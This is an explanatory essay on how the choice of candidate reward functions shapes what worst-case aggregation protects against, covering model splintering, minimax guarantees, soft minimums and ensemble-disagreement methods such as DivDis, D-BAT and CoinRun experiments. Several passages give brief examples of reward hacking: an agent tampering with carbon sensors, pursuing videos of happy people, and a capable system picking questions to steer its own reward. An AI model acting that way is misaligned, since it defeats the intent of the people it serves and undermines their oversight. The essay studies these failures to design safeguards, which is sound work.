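# How the choice of candidate reward extrapolations determines what worst-case aggregation protects against

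## Rewards that extend in more than one way

Worst-case aggregation is a cautious way to choose what an AI agent should do when its instructions have more than one reading. Its users collect several scoring rules that all agree with the instructions so far, score each possible action under every rule, and choose the action whose lowest score is highest. The method belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. It addresses a problem that arises whenever an agent learns what people want in one setting and then has to act in another. The protection it offers depends on which scoring rules its users collect.

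The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act so as to obtain reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives standard formal definitions. An environment has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. A reward function R assigns a real number R(s, a, s′) to each transition, in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. A policy determines how the agent acts by assigning to each state a probability distribution over actions. The return of a sequence of transitions is the sum of their rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

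Writing a reward function by hand is hard for most real tasks, so designers often have the system infer one from training data, such as expert demonstrations, people's comparisons between two courses of action, or situations labeled with rewards. During deployment, when the trained system acts in the world, it may meet situations unlike those in the data. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch distribution shift.

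### When features come apart

Many shifts do no harm. A car in a colour that the system has never seen is still a car. A shift causes trouble when it breaks the concept in which people stated the goal. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. Before the twentieth century, death meant that the heart had stopped, which was easy to check and went together with everything else that mattered: the person never responded again and the brain began to decay. Surgeons then learned to stop a heart and restart it, so an AI police officer using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

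Franklin and colleagues use the term "model splintering" for cases where features that used to occur together separate, so that a label covering all of them no longer applies cleanly. A reward attached to that label splinters too. They call the repair "concept extrapolation", which means extending the concept to the new environment while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of that primer, gives a small formal example in which an agent interacts with people one at a time, and each person clicks "happy" or "disappointed" afterward. He writes the agent's model of the world as M = (F, Q), where F is a set of features and Q is a probability distribution over their values. F contains the reward R, the agent's policy f_π, and f_h, which is 1 for a happy click and 0 otherwise. Throughout the training data, R equals f_h.

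Suppose the agent adds a feature for the person's mood at the start. Q becomes more accurate, since cheerful people presumably click "happy" more often, and the reward stays as clear as before. Now suppose it adds f_s, which records whether the person smiles. In the old data, people smiled almost exactly when the reward was 1, so the reward might depend on clicks, smiles, or some blend of the two. In Armstrong's view, the rewarded feature has splintered at this point but the reward has not, because any policy that raises clicks also raises smiles. The reward splinters once clicks and smiles stop occurring together, as when a smiling customer leaves before filling in the survey or a bored one clicks at random.

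The agent's own actions can also make candidate rewards diverge. Franklin and colleagues describe a system meant to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, with a network of sensors to measure its success. Sensor readings and actual carbon dioxide agree until the system finds a way to tamper with the sensors. But more knowledge can sometimes help. In another of Armstrong's cases, an agent works as both police officer and social worker, and happiness and enforcing the law never conflicted in its training. If it later forms the broader concept of what its programmers approve of, both old goals become instances of that concept, and the agent may have a way to handle conflicts between them.

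Armstrong also proposed a number for how far a reward has splintered. Let d(r, R) be the distance between a reward function r and R on the labelled data, and let c(r) be the complexity of r. The weight w(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)) is then large for simple functions that fit well. Let m(r) be the highest expected value of r that any policy achieves. The measure is

Σ w(r) m(r) − m(Σ w(r) r).

The term on the left is what the agent could get if it could maximise each function separately. The term on the right is the most that one policy can get for the weighted mix. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when a single policy is best for every function. For example, an agent might have two functions, clicks and smiles, with weight ½ each, and a choice between an action worth 1 in clicks and 0 in smiles and an action worth 0 in clicks and 1 in smiles. Separate maximisation would give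 1 and a single policy gives ½, so the difference is ½. If the difference is above some threshold, the agent should stop treating its reward as settled.

### Why the data do not settle the matter

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes his best-known example, an AI that learns from videos of happy people. One reward function that fits the videos is "make humans happy". Another is "make videos of happy humans", and a powerful enough agent pursuing it might fill the universe with such videos. More videos of the same kind cannot distinguish the two, because each one fits both equally well.

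Armstrong concedes that the video reading is always the best explanation of the data, since it fits perfectly. He strongly believes, though he says he has not proved, that the intended reading is not much worse. A system with a decent model of the world already has some idea that there are people who are sometimes happy and sometimes sad, and the footage matches that idea far better than it matches stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If the intended reading is much harder to find than he thinks, a search for plausible readings may never find it.

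Trained systems have already made mistakes of this kind. Franklin and colleagues cite a classifier that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays but had learned to recognise chest drains, which are used to treat collapsed lungs. They also cite CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, agents tended to ignore it and run to the right.

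Skalse and colleagues state the general point mathematically. D(R) is the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) is whatever the designers want to compute from R, usually an optimal policy. If R* is the true reward function, even a learner with unlimited data can at best find some R′ with D(R′) = D(R*), and there are often many. This ambiguity is harmless if D(R₁) = D(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), because every function that fits the data then leads to the same behaviour.

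Some ambiguity about the reward function is harmless in every environment. If Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition does not change the ranking of policies. Along an endless sequence of transitions, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. Other ambiguity is harmless only in the training environment. Changing the reward for a transition that cannot happen there has no effect on any policy's expected return in training. If deployment makes that transition possible, optimizing two reward functions that were interchangeable in training may lead to opposite behavior.

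The number of readings also depends on what the agent knows. In the interview, Armstrong gives the example of an image task in which a 0 above another 0 is labelled "zero" and a 1 above another 1 is labelled "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but any curve or stroke could also be used to tell the two kinds of image apart, so the labelled images allow hundreds of readings. Unlabelled images narrow these down. If the agent sees many images of a 0 above a 1, the useful distinction is between readings based on the upper digit and readings based on the lower one. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, the distinction between left and right matters instead.

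### Generating readings and choosing among them

A candidate is a reward function that fits the training data and extends the reward to new situations. The candidate set is all the candidates under consideration. The true extension is the reward function that people would want the agent to follow in the new setting, if there is exactly one. Armstrong divides the work into generating candidates and then choosing among them. He calls these stages "diversify" and "disambiguate" after a machine-learning paper, *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), whose method trains models to disagree on new data.

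Armstrong thinks that getting the right reward among an AI's candidates is harder than choosing between them, though most questions he gets are about the choice. If an AI is unsure whether its reward is for happy humans or for videos of happy humans, someone can simply tell it which one they meant. The worse case is an AI that never had the right reward among its candidates. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019), an essay on when it is safe to optimise an imperfect measure, treats this absence as the extreme form of a problem that is "probably the most important in this area".

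Armstrong treats asking people as a stopgap that works only while the system is less capable than its supervisors. A more capable system could foresee which answer each question would bring, so by choosing the question it would in effect choose its own reward. In some cases there may be no answer, because people have never settled how a concept such as liberty extends to circumstances far from their own. For these situations, Armstrong proposes a conservative mix, in which the agent keeps several candidate rewards and looks for a policy that does tolerably well on all of them.

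Maximising an ordinary weighted sum of candidate rewards can mean neglecting one of them entirely. In Armstrong's 2019 essay, a robot can stay put or move one square left or right each turn. It gives a probability of 50.1% to the hypothesis that each turn on the left-hand square earns 1, and 49.9% to the same hypothesis about the right-hand square. To maximise the expected total, it goes left and stays there forever, ignoring the other candidate because of a difference of 0.2 percentage points. Armstrong then adds a discount on later turns and mildly diminishing returns, so that after n turns on a square the next one there earns 1/(log n + 1). With these changes, the best policy keeps returning to both squares.

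A sum of logarithms has a similar effect, and Armstrong offers log R₁ + log R₂ as a simple mix for the video case. Suppose a share x of the agent's resources goes to happy humans and the rest to videos, and each reward is proportional to its share. Then log x + log(1 − x) is highest at x = ½. The logarithm of either share falls without limit as that share approaches zero, so the agent never abandons either candidate. It produces a great many happy humans as well as a great many videos of them. However, logarithms require positive rewards, and many rewards can be zero or negative. Armstrong has also suggested a soft minimum, a smooth average that gives most weight to the lowest scores. Under the worst-case rule, only the lowest score counts, so the agent chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across the candidate set is highest.

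Armstrong told AXRP that the conservative mix is "more a placeholder than a full method". Daniel Filan, the interviewer, raised a case that it handles badly, in which someone has always wanted a high bank balance. One candidate continues that wish indefinitely, while another reverses it once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Both fit the past perfectly, but after the switch there is no outcome that both count as good. Armstrong answered that nothing in human behaviour supports such a reversal, and that for every odd candidate of this sort there is an equally odd one that pulls the other way, so they roughly cancel in an average. That may be right about averages, but it doesn't help when using a minimum, because a high score from one candidate does not raise a low score from another. Armstrong himself accepts that conservative mixing fails for strictly opposed values, such as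 wishes for human flourishing and for suffering, though a wish for flourishing combines easily with a wish for paperclips.

### Five plans and four candidates

An invented example brings these difficulties together. An agent learns to serve customers, and during training all it can do is serve them well or badly. Customers who get good service click "happy", smile, and are better off for it. In deployment the agent has wider powers and five plans to choose from. It can automate the surveys so that they always record a happy click, pay people to smile, serve people well, hand out a drug that lifts their mood and later harms them, or do nothing. Four candidates agree on everything that happened in training and give the plans these scores:

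| Plan | Click reward | Smile reward | Well-being reward | "Forbid" reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Automate the surveys | 10 | 0 | −5 | −100 |
| Pay people to smile | 0 | 10 | −5 | −100 |
| Serve people well | 6 | 6 | 6 | −100 |
| Hand out the drug | 7 | 7 | −8 | −100 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The well-being reward is the true extension. The click and smile rewards are the two halves of Armstrong's splintered feature, and each gives its top score to a plan that produces the click or the smile without the service. The drug scores well on both because people who take it click "happy" and smile, and the harm comes later, when neither reward measures it. The "forbid" reward matches the other three on every training example but penalizes every action in the new setting. It is similar to Filan's reversing bank balance. No amount of training data can provide evidence against it, because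 it differs from the others only in situations that the data do not contain.

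## What the worst-case rule guarantees

Let S be the candidate set, J(π, R) the expected return of policy π under reward function R, and π_S the policy that the worst-case rule picks. V(S) is the lowest return of π_S across the candidates:

V(S) = max over policies π of [ min over R in S of J(π, R) ].

The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) analyse this problem for an agent that knows how its environment works but knows only that its reward function belongs to some set. If the set is finite, linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can find π_S. It finds the largest number t for which some policy π satisfies J(π, R) ≥ t for every candidate R.

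A policy may choose actions at random, and sometimes the best policy under the worst-case rule has to. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, there are two actions and two candidates. The first candidate assigns a reward of 1 per turn to the first action and 0 to the second, and the other candidate does the reverse. An agent that always takes the same action gets no reward under one of the candidates, while an agent that flips a fair coin each turn averages ½ per turn under both.

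### The region that the guarantee covers

If the true extension R* is in S, then J(π_S, R*) is one of the returns included in the minimum, so it is at least V(S). This bound holds even if we don't know which candidate is R*.

Adding a candidate to S never raises V(S). Each policy's minimum is then taken over one more value, so it either falls or stays the same. The highest of those minimums therefore cannot rise.

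The guarantee also covers any weighted average of the candidates, R_w = w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, even if R_w is not on the list. Expected return is linear in the reward, so J(π_S, R_w) is the same weighted average of the returns J(π_S, R_i). Each of those returns is at least V(S), so their average is too. For example, if people turn out to care 70% about one candidate and 30% about another, the chosen policy's expected return under that combined reward is still at least V(S).

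This last result assumes that the agent does not see its rewards as it acts. With γ = 0.9, the coin-flipping agent earns ½/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Grand-Clément points out that an agent that sees its rewards can do better. It tries one action at random, checks whether it received 1 or 0, and from then on plays the action that gives 1. Its expected return is ½ + γ/(1 − γ), or 9.5, under either candidate. This higher guarantee does not extend to averages of the two candidates. If the true reward is an even blend of them, both actions give ½ at every step and the agent earns only 5.

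Now suppose R* is only close to an average, so that for every policy the returns under R* and R_w differ by at most e. Then

J(π_S, R*) ≥ J(π_S, R_w) − e ≥ V(S) − e.

Here e is a difference in total return, so small errors on single steps can add up to a large e. If the two functions differ by at most δ on each transition, the total difference can reach δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 per step can produce a total difference of 10. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, by Syed and Schapire, has a similar term in its guarantee for an agent that knows which features people care about but not how much. The bound there includes twice this term, plus the errors from approximate planning.

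Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, worked out exactly how much return a policy loses in the worst case when S contains a central reward function R₀ and every reward function within a distance α of it. The worst-case return of π is J(π, R₀) minus α times a measure of how concentrated the policy's visits are. That measure depends on how distance is defined. If distance is the largest difference from R₀ at any single point, every policy loses the same α/(1 − γ), so the rule picks the policy it would have picked for R₀ alone. If distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, a policy loses less when its visits are more spread out. In a single decision, committing to one action loses α, while an even lottery over two actions loses about 0.71α.

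None of this limits e, and neither do the training data, because they don't determine the rewards for unseen transitions. Subtracting M from any candidate's reward for one unseen transition that π_S sometimes makes lowers the return of π_S under that function by M times the expected discounted number of such transitions. M can be arbitrarily large, but V(S) stays the same because the altered function is not in S. If every member of an ensemble misses the true reward, its users therefore can't use this calculation to detect such a loss in advance.

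### Solving the table

In the customer-service example, suppose the set contains only the click and smile rewards. The lowest score is 0 for automating the surveys, paying people to smile or doing nothing, 6 for serving people well and 7 for the drug, so the rule selects handing out the drug. No lottery over the plans does better, because no plan's click and smile scores average more than 7, and the lower of two scores cannot exceed their average.

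The guarantee of 7 holds for clicks, smiles and every blend of them. The true extension is well-being, which gives the drug −8. The drug scores 7 under every blend, so well-being is at least 15 away from each of them. The nearest blend is exactly 15 away, so the bound V(S) − e is 7 − 15 = −8, which equals the drug's true value. If the true value were −8,000, the rule would make the same choice and the guarantee would still be 7.

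With well-being in the set, the lowest scores become −5, −5, 6, −8 and 0, so the rule picks good service. A lottery again cannot help, since no plan scores above 6 on well-being. V(S) has fallen from 7 to 6, but the true value of the chosen plan has risen from −8 to 6. A high V(S) is therefore poor evidence of a good candidate set. Deleting the most restrictive candidate never lowers V(S) and can raise it.

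The missing candidate does not have to be accurate for the rule to prefer good service. Suppose the candidate is a crude version of well-being that gives the drug 5 instead of −8 and agrees with well-being everywhere else. The drug's lowest score is then 5, so the rule still prefers good service. But the crude version is off by 13 on the drug, so the approximation result's best lower bound is well below the 6 that people actually receive. The formal guarantee can be far too pessimistic when a candidate misjudges how bad a plan is but correctly ranks it below the alternative.

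Scores above a plan's minimum also have no effect on the rule's choice. Suppose a sixth plan matched good service on clicks and well-being but scored 9 on smiles. Both plans would have a lowest score of 6, so the rule would not favor the better one. Grand-Clément proves that no other policy can beat a worst-case choice under every candidate, but another may match it under some and beat it under the rest. Choosing the tied policy with the highest total score prevents this.

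### The weighting behind the choice

A worst-case agent may seem to do without probabilities. In fact its choice is always the best one for some assignment of probabilities to the candidates. Syed and Schapire describe the problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights on the rewards, trying to make the weighted return as low as possible. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of play does not matter:

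V(S) = min over weights w of [ max over policies π of J(π, R_w) ].

Let w* be a weighting that attains this minimum. No policy earns more than V(S) under the blend R_w*, and the chosen policy π_S earns at least V(S) under it, because the guarantee extends to weighted averages of the candidates. So π_S is optimal for R_w*, and an ordinary expected-reward maximiser that used w* as its probabilities could have picked it.

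Choosing the candidate set S therefore amounts to choosing a range of priors, or probabilities held before further evidence arrives. The range contains every probability distribution over the members of S, and the rule optimises for the least favourable one. A reward function outside S is not represented by any of these priors unless it is a weighted average of members of S.

In the table, good service scores 6 under all three rewards and so under every weighting. If well-being has weight u and the other two rewards share the rest, the drug scores 7(1 − u) − 8u = 7 − 15u. The two plans tie at u = 1/15, and good service wins at any larger weight. A designer who gave well-being a one-in-ten chance could therefore reject the drug by taking a weighted average. The disaster in the two-candidate case happened because well-being had no weight.

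The tie also shows why finding w* is not enough. With u = 1/15 and the rest split evenly, no plan scores above 6, so this is one of the least favourable weightings. Both good service and the drug are optimal for it, so a planner that chose between them at random might hand out the drug. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same point about agents that know their reward but are unsure how their environment works. A policy that is optimal for the worst-case prior need not have the best worst-case performance.

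Syed and Schapire's algorithm avoids this by keeping a series of policies. It starts with equal weights on the features, finds an optimal policy for the weighted reward, and then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did badly. After many rounds it returns a lottery over all the policies it found. The number of rounds needed grows logarithmically with the number of features. In their main version, each policy's score is its margin over a human expert. For any weighting, some policy does at least as well as the expert, so by the minimax theorem the guaranteed margin is never negative, apart from estimation errors.

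Armstrong regards the link to probabilities as a reason to use probabilities openly. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, he argues that anyone with a good reason to prefer the minimum can build that reason into a weighted mix, which, unlike the minimum, can also balance it against other gains. He imagines an enormous number of variables, only one of which is essential, and nobody knows which. An agent using the minimum must treat every variable as essential. If one has already gone below zero, the agent will give up almost any amount of ordinary value for a tiny chance of restoring it. He describes his argument as "not fully proven", and allows that a minimum might be safer in practice if people are too clever when they try to write down all their trade-offs.

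The minimax theorem supports part of this, since it supplies a mix for every worst-case choice, but the weights in that mix depend on the available plans. With good service on the list, a weight of 1/15 on well-being is enough to justify the worst-case choice. Without good service, the rule chooses to do nothing, which guarantees 0. The weight on well-being must then be at least ½, because otherwise automating the surveys, paying for smiles or handing out the drug would have a positive average. Someone's probability that people meant well-being should not rise because a good plan became unavailable, so the weights w* describe how the rule behaves and should not be read as beliefs.

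An agent can also take a minimum within each candidate and average across candidates. Armstrong tries this in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, where an agent divides a budget among 1,005 variables. People care about 105 of them, but the agent can identify only five of these. Some of the other 1,000 variables are "stiff", meaning that raising them takes 40 times as much of the budget. When the agent maximises the expected average of the variables people care about, it leaves the stiff ones barely above zero. If it maximises their expected minimum instead, it neglects the stiff ones only when there are few. With 40 stiff variables, people almost certainly care about at least one, so the agent raises them all. A worst-case rule over the possible lists of variables people care about would protect every variable, however few were stiff and however unlikely people were to care about those.

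### Soft minimums and logarithms

As an agent adjusts its policy, the minimum can switch abruptly from one candidate to another, which causes difficulties for training methods that rely on smooth changes. The soft minimum avoids these jumps. For scores x₁, …, xₙ and a sharpness β > 0, it is

softmin(x) = −(1/β) log[ (exp(−βx₁) + … + exp(−βxₙ)) / n ].

With β close to zero this is nearly the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the minimum. Let m be the lowest score. The quantity in square brackets is at most exp(−βm), since no term is larger than that, and at least exp(−βm)/n, since the lowest score contributes that much alone. Taking logarithms gives

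m ≤ softmin(x) ≤ m + log(n)/β.

A policy with the highest soft minimum therefore has a lowest return of at least V(S) − log(n)/β. With three candidates, that return could fall short of V(S) by about 1.1 points when the sharpness β is 1 and by 11 points when β is 0.1. The 11-point loss is larger than the return of any plan in the table.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which studies training on a reward learned from people's judgements, replaces a hard maximum with a smooth approximation. Lowering the temperature, which is equivalent to raising the sharpness β, brings the approximation closer to the exact maximum but makes the estimate from a limited sample of responses less reliable.

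Unlike the hard minimum, the soft minimum changes when a candidate is listed twice. At a sharpness of 0.1, the drug's scores of 7, 7 and −8 have a soft minimum of about −0.7. Listing well-being twice lowers it to about −3.1, while the hard minimum stays at −8. Duplicates can also make the drug score higher than good service. This happens if the list contains 17 copies each of the click and smile rewards and one copy of well-being, which raises the drug's soft minimum to 6.05. At a sharpness of 1, the drug would beat good service only if well-being made up less than about one part in 1.9 million of the list.

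An identity proved in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) explains this sensitivity. In its version for minimums, it is

softmin(x) = min over weights p of [ p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ + (1/β) KL(p‖u) ].

The distribution u gives every entry on the list equal weight, and KL(p‖u), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p departs from u. It is zero when the two are the same. The opponent in the game can still shift weight towards the lowest scores, but now incurs a penalty for departing from equal weights. A higher sharpness reduces this penalty. Listing a candidate twice doubles its starting weight relative to every other candidate. Designers can replace u with weights that make copies share a single portion, but they are then choosing a prior explicitly.

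Armstrong's logarithmic mix, log R₁ + log R₂, addresses another weakness of the minimum, its dependence on units. Applied to expected returns, the mix favours the policy with the highest product of returns. Multiplying one reward by 10 adds log 10 to every policy's total, which doesn't change the ranking. In the two-candidate version of the example, however, halving every click score changes the worst-case choice from the drug to a lottery with probability 10/17 on the drug and 7/17 on automating the surveys. The logarithmic mix chooses the drug in both cases.

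The logarithmic mix requires positive rewards, however. Adding a constant to every well-being score can make them all positive, but the choice then depends on the constant. With a constant of 9, good service has a product of 6 × 6 × 15 = 540 and the drug has 7 × 7 × 1 = 49, so the mix selects good service. With a constant of 100, the products are 3,816 and 4,508, so it selects the drug. The choice changes at a constant of about 47. The plain minimum has the same weakness, because after adding 100 to every well-being score, only clicks and smiles can be lowest.

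Added constants do cancel if the agent minimises its largest regret, the gap between what a policy earns under a candidate and the most that any policy could earn under it. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) favours this criterion because maximising the worst-case value, or "security level", tends to produce overly conservative policies. In the table, however, the less cautious choice is worse under the true extension. The largest regret is 4 for good service and 14 for the drug, but a lottery that serves people well with probability 11/15 and hands out the drug with probability 4/15 lowers this to about 3.7. Under the true extension, that lottery is worth about 2.3, compared with 6 for the worst-case choice.

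## Generating candidates by training models that disagree

The worst-case rule gives no protection against a reading missing from the candidate set, so designers need a way to find readings. One way is to train several models on the same labelled data and penalise them for agreeing on unlabelled data from the new setting. Designers don't have to list the relevant features in advance, because the models learn their own. Most experiments with this method use image classifiers, but a classifier whose two labels are "rewarded" and "not rewarded" is a simple reward function.

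### Why different seeds give similar models

The obvious way to get several candidates is to train a neural network repeatedly with different random seeds, but the resulting networks tend to rely on the same feature. The seed sets the network's initial weights, which gradient descent then adjusts in small steps to reduce errors. When several features predict the labels equally well, gradient descent tends to settle on the simplest, and changing the seed doesn't remove this simplicity bias. Once that feature accounts for the labels, few errors remain to push the network towards another.

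Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Agree to Disagree* how strong this bias can be. They coloured images of handwritten digits so that each digit always had its own colour, and a network could learn either the colour or the shape. An ordinary network learned the colours, so on test images with random colours it recognised 12.3% of the digits, when guessing would give about 10%.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* tests an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. The labelled photographs showed waterbirds in front of water and landbirds in front of land, and the test photographs also included the two opposite combinations. Two independently trained networks, used together, were right only 34.8% of the time on the combination where they did worst. Using a few labelled test photographs to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, so neither network was a good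 candidate. In a small artificial task with three usable features, separately trained models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three rather than on a single easy one, but they were still too alike to represent the different readings of the data.

### Heads with independent predictions

DivDis, the method that *Diversify and Disambiguate* introduced, trains one network with several output heads. The heads share the layers that extract features from an image, but each makes its own prediction. The training loss for heads f₁, …, f_N is

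Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)),

where the middle sum runs over pairs of different heads. L(fᵢ) is the cross-entropy on the labelled data, the average of −log of the probability that head i gives to the correct label. I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data. It measures how much one prediction reveals about the other, and it is zero when they are statistically independent. The last term keeps each head's overall mix of labels close to an expected mix p(y), usually the mix in the labelled data. Without it, a head could make its predictions independent of the others by giving every new image the same label.

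The standard illustration has labelled photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. If a rule can use only the animal and the background, four rules fit the labels:

| New photograph | Animal rule | Background rule | "Cow or grass" rule | "Cow and grass" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow | cow | camel |
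| Camel on sand | camel | camel | camel | camel |

Suppose the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of all four kinds of photograph. Two heads that both use the background have a mutual information of log 2, or about 0.69, the highest possible with two labels. The background rule and the "cow or grass" rule have a mutual information of about 0.22. The animal and background rules have zero, because each of the four pairs of answers occurs a quarter of the time, and they are the only pair in the table with zero mutual information. The penalty therefore favours one head for the animal and one for the background. A person can then choose between them by labelling one photograph of a cow in the desert, or a cautious agent can keep both.

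The method penalises dependence between heads because two heads can disagree and still rely on the same features. A head that reverses every answer of another disagrees with it completely, but their mutual information is log 2, the same as for an exact copy.

On the bird photographs, where the unlabelled set included all four combinations, DivDis reached 82.4% on the hardest of them. In another test, each image joined a digit to a vehicle, and in the labelled data zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. When the test data broke this link, DivDis classified over 75% of vehicles correctly, while three established methods did no better than guessing. One label was enough to identify the better head. On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, DivDis detected tumours with 90.4% accuracy, against 86.7% for the best rival. It did less well on celebrity photographs, with 55.0% on the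 hardest group. A rival reached 81.1% there when tuned with group labels, but only 40.6% when tuned without them.

### Training each model against the earlier ones

Pagliardini and colleagues developed a similar method, called D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains separate models one after another. The first model, h₁, learns from the labelled data in the ordinary way. The next, h₂, minimises

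L(h₂) + α A(h₁, h₂),

where A is the average over the unlabelled data of

−log[ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ].

Here p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ assigns to label 0, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The bracket is the probability that labels sampled independently from the two models' predictions would differ. A is therefore small when the models disagree confidently, and α sets the weight of disagreement relative to fit. Each later model has to disagree with all the earlier ones.

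The worst-case argument for this assumes that at least one rule is right about both the labelled data and the new setting. We don't know which rule that is, but it must fit the labelled data, so the error of h₁ in the new setting cannot exceed its greatest disagreement with any rule that fits. D-BAT searches those rules for the one that disagrees most with h₁. The result, h₂, shows how wrong h₁ could be, but it may not be correct itself.

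In the animal example, h₁ would probably use the background. If every unlabelled photograph shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass, h₂ can fit the labels and disagree with h₁ on every unlabelled photograph by using the animal. Pagliardini and colleagues proved a similar result for a task in which colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in the labelled data. If h₁ uses only colour, and the unlabelled examples are spread evenly over the missing combinations of colour and shape, the best h₂ uses only shape.

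With D-BAT, accuracy on the coloured digits rose from 12.3% to 90.2%. On images that joined a digit to a car or truck, it rose from 50.0% to 73.3%, but when the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks, accuracy reached only 58.0%. On photographs of household and office objects, where the experimenters had not built in a misleading feature, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

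D-BAT's penalty stands in for a count of disagreements, which gradient descent cannot use directly because a count changes in jumps. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that two related losses can reach their optimum without producing the greatest possible disagreement, and they noted that D-BAT's loss has no guarantee against this either. Their replacement has such a guarantee, at least in the limit where the model can represent any function, and it found more disagreement than the older losses in almost 80% of the cases they tested. A search using one of the older losses may therefore fail to find a rival reading even when one exists.

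### Two rewards for CoinRun

In the platform game CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "go right" fit an agent's training rewards equally well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents were less likely to run past the coin when it was placed at random in some training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find it anywhere in the tests. Designers who can vary the rewarded examples like this may not need to generate candidates.

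Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to solve the problem without new rewards. They used ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a proprietary method from their company, Aligned AI, which uses unlabelled data to find different readings of the reward. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and received no rewards. It moved mostly to the right and recorded images from the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

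The team then tested agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---:|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin reward | 71.70% |

The person supplied one bit of information by choosing between two images that showed what each reward favoured. The low-skill baseline matters because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. Standard training beat this baseline by 3.63 percentage points, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to the agent avoiding monsters and lava. The final ACE agent beat the baseline by 16.20 points.

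This is a company's report on its own unpublished algorithm, tested in one game whose reward has two well-known interpretations. It suggests that a system can generate the missing reward without being shown it. However, the agent that kept both rewards maximised their average, so the experiment did not test the worst-case rule. Even with the coin reward confirmed, the agent missed the coin in 28% of levels, so either the learned reward or the agent's play was imperfect.

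A more recent remedy keeps the same set of rewards but changes how the agent trains. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal when it approximately maximises expected reward, but not when it minimises its largest expected regret. In grid-world experiments, training methods that chose levels by regret were more robust than choosing levels at random, although they did not always find the policy the theory requires.

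### What determines which candidates appear

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied how much these methods depend on their components. They assumed that an oracle always picks the best model from each set, so their results measure how close the best candidate came to the truth. Coverage, meaning that the candidate set contains the true extension, depends on that closeness.

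They described the unlabelled data by its spurious ratio, the share of examples on which the misleading rule gives the correct answer. If the photographs show only cows on sand and camels on grass, the ratio for the background rule is 0. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, it is ½. On the images of digits and vehicles, D-BAT worked best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at ½, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other ratios. As the ratio approaches 1, both methods must fall to chance, because the unlabelled data no longer contain examples on which the rules disagree.

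The animal example shows why D-BAT and DivDis work best at different ratios. At a ratio of 0, the animal and background rules give opposite answers to every unlabelled photograph. D-BAT rewards this, but DivDis penalises it as heavily as identical answers. At a ratio of ½, the rules are independent, which is ideal for DivDis, but they still agree on half the photographs, so D-BAT pushes them further apart. Choosing the right loss therefore requires estimating the ratio, which depends on true labels in the new setting that designers don't have.

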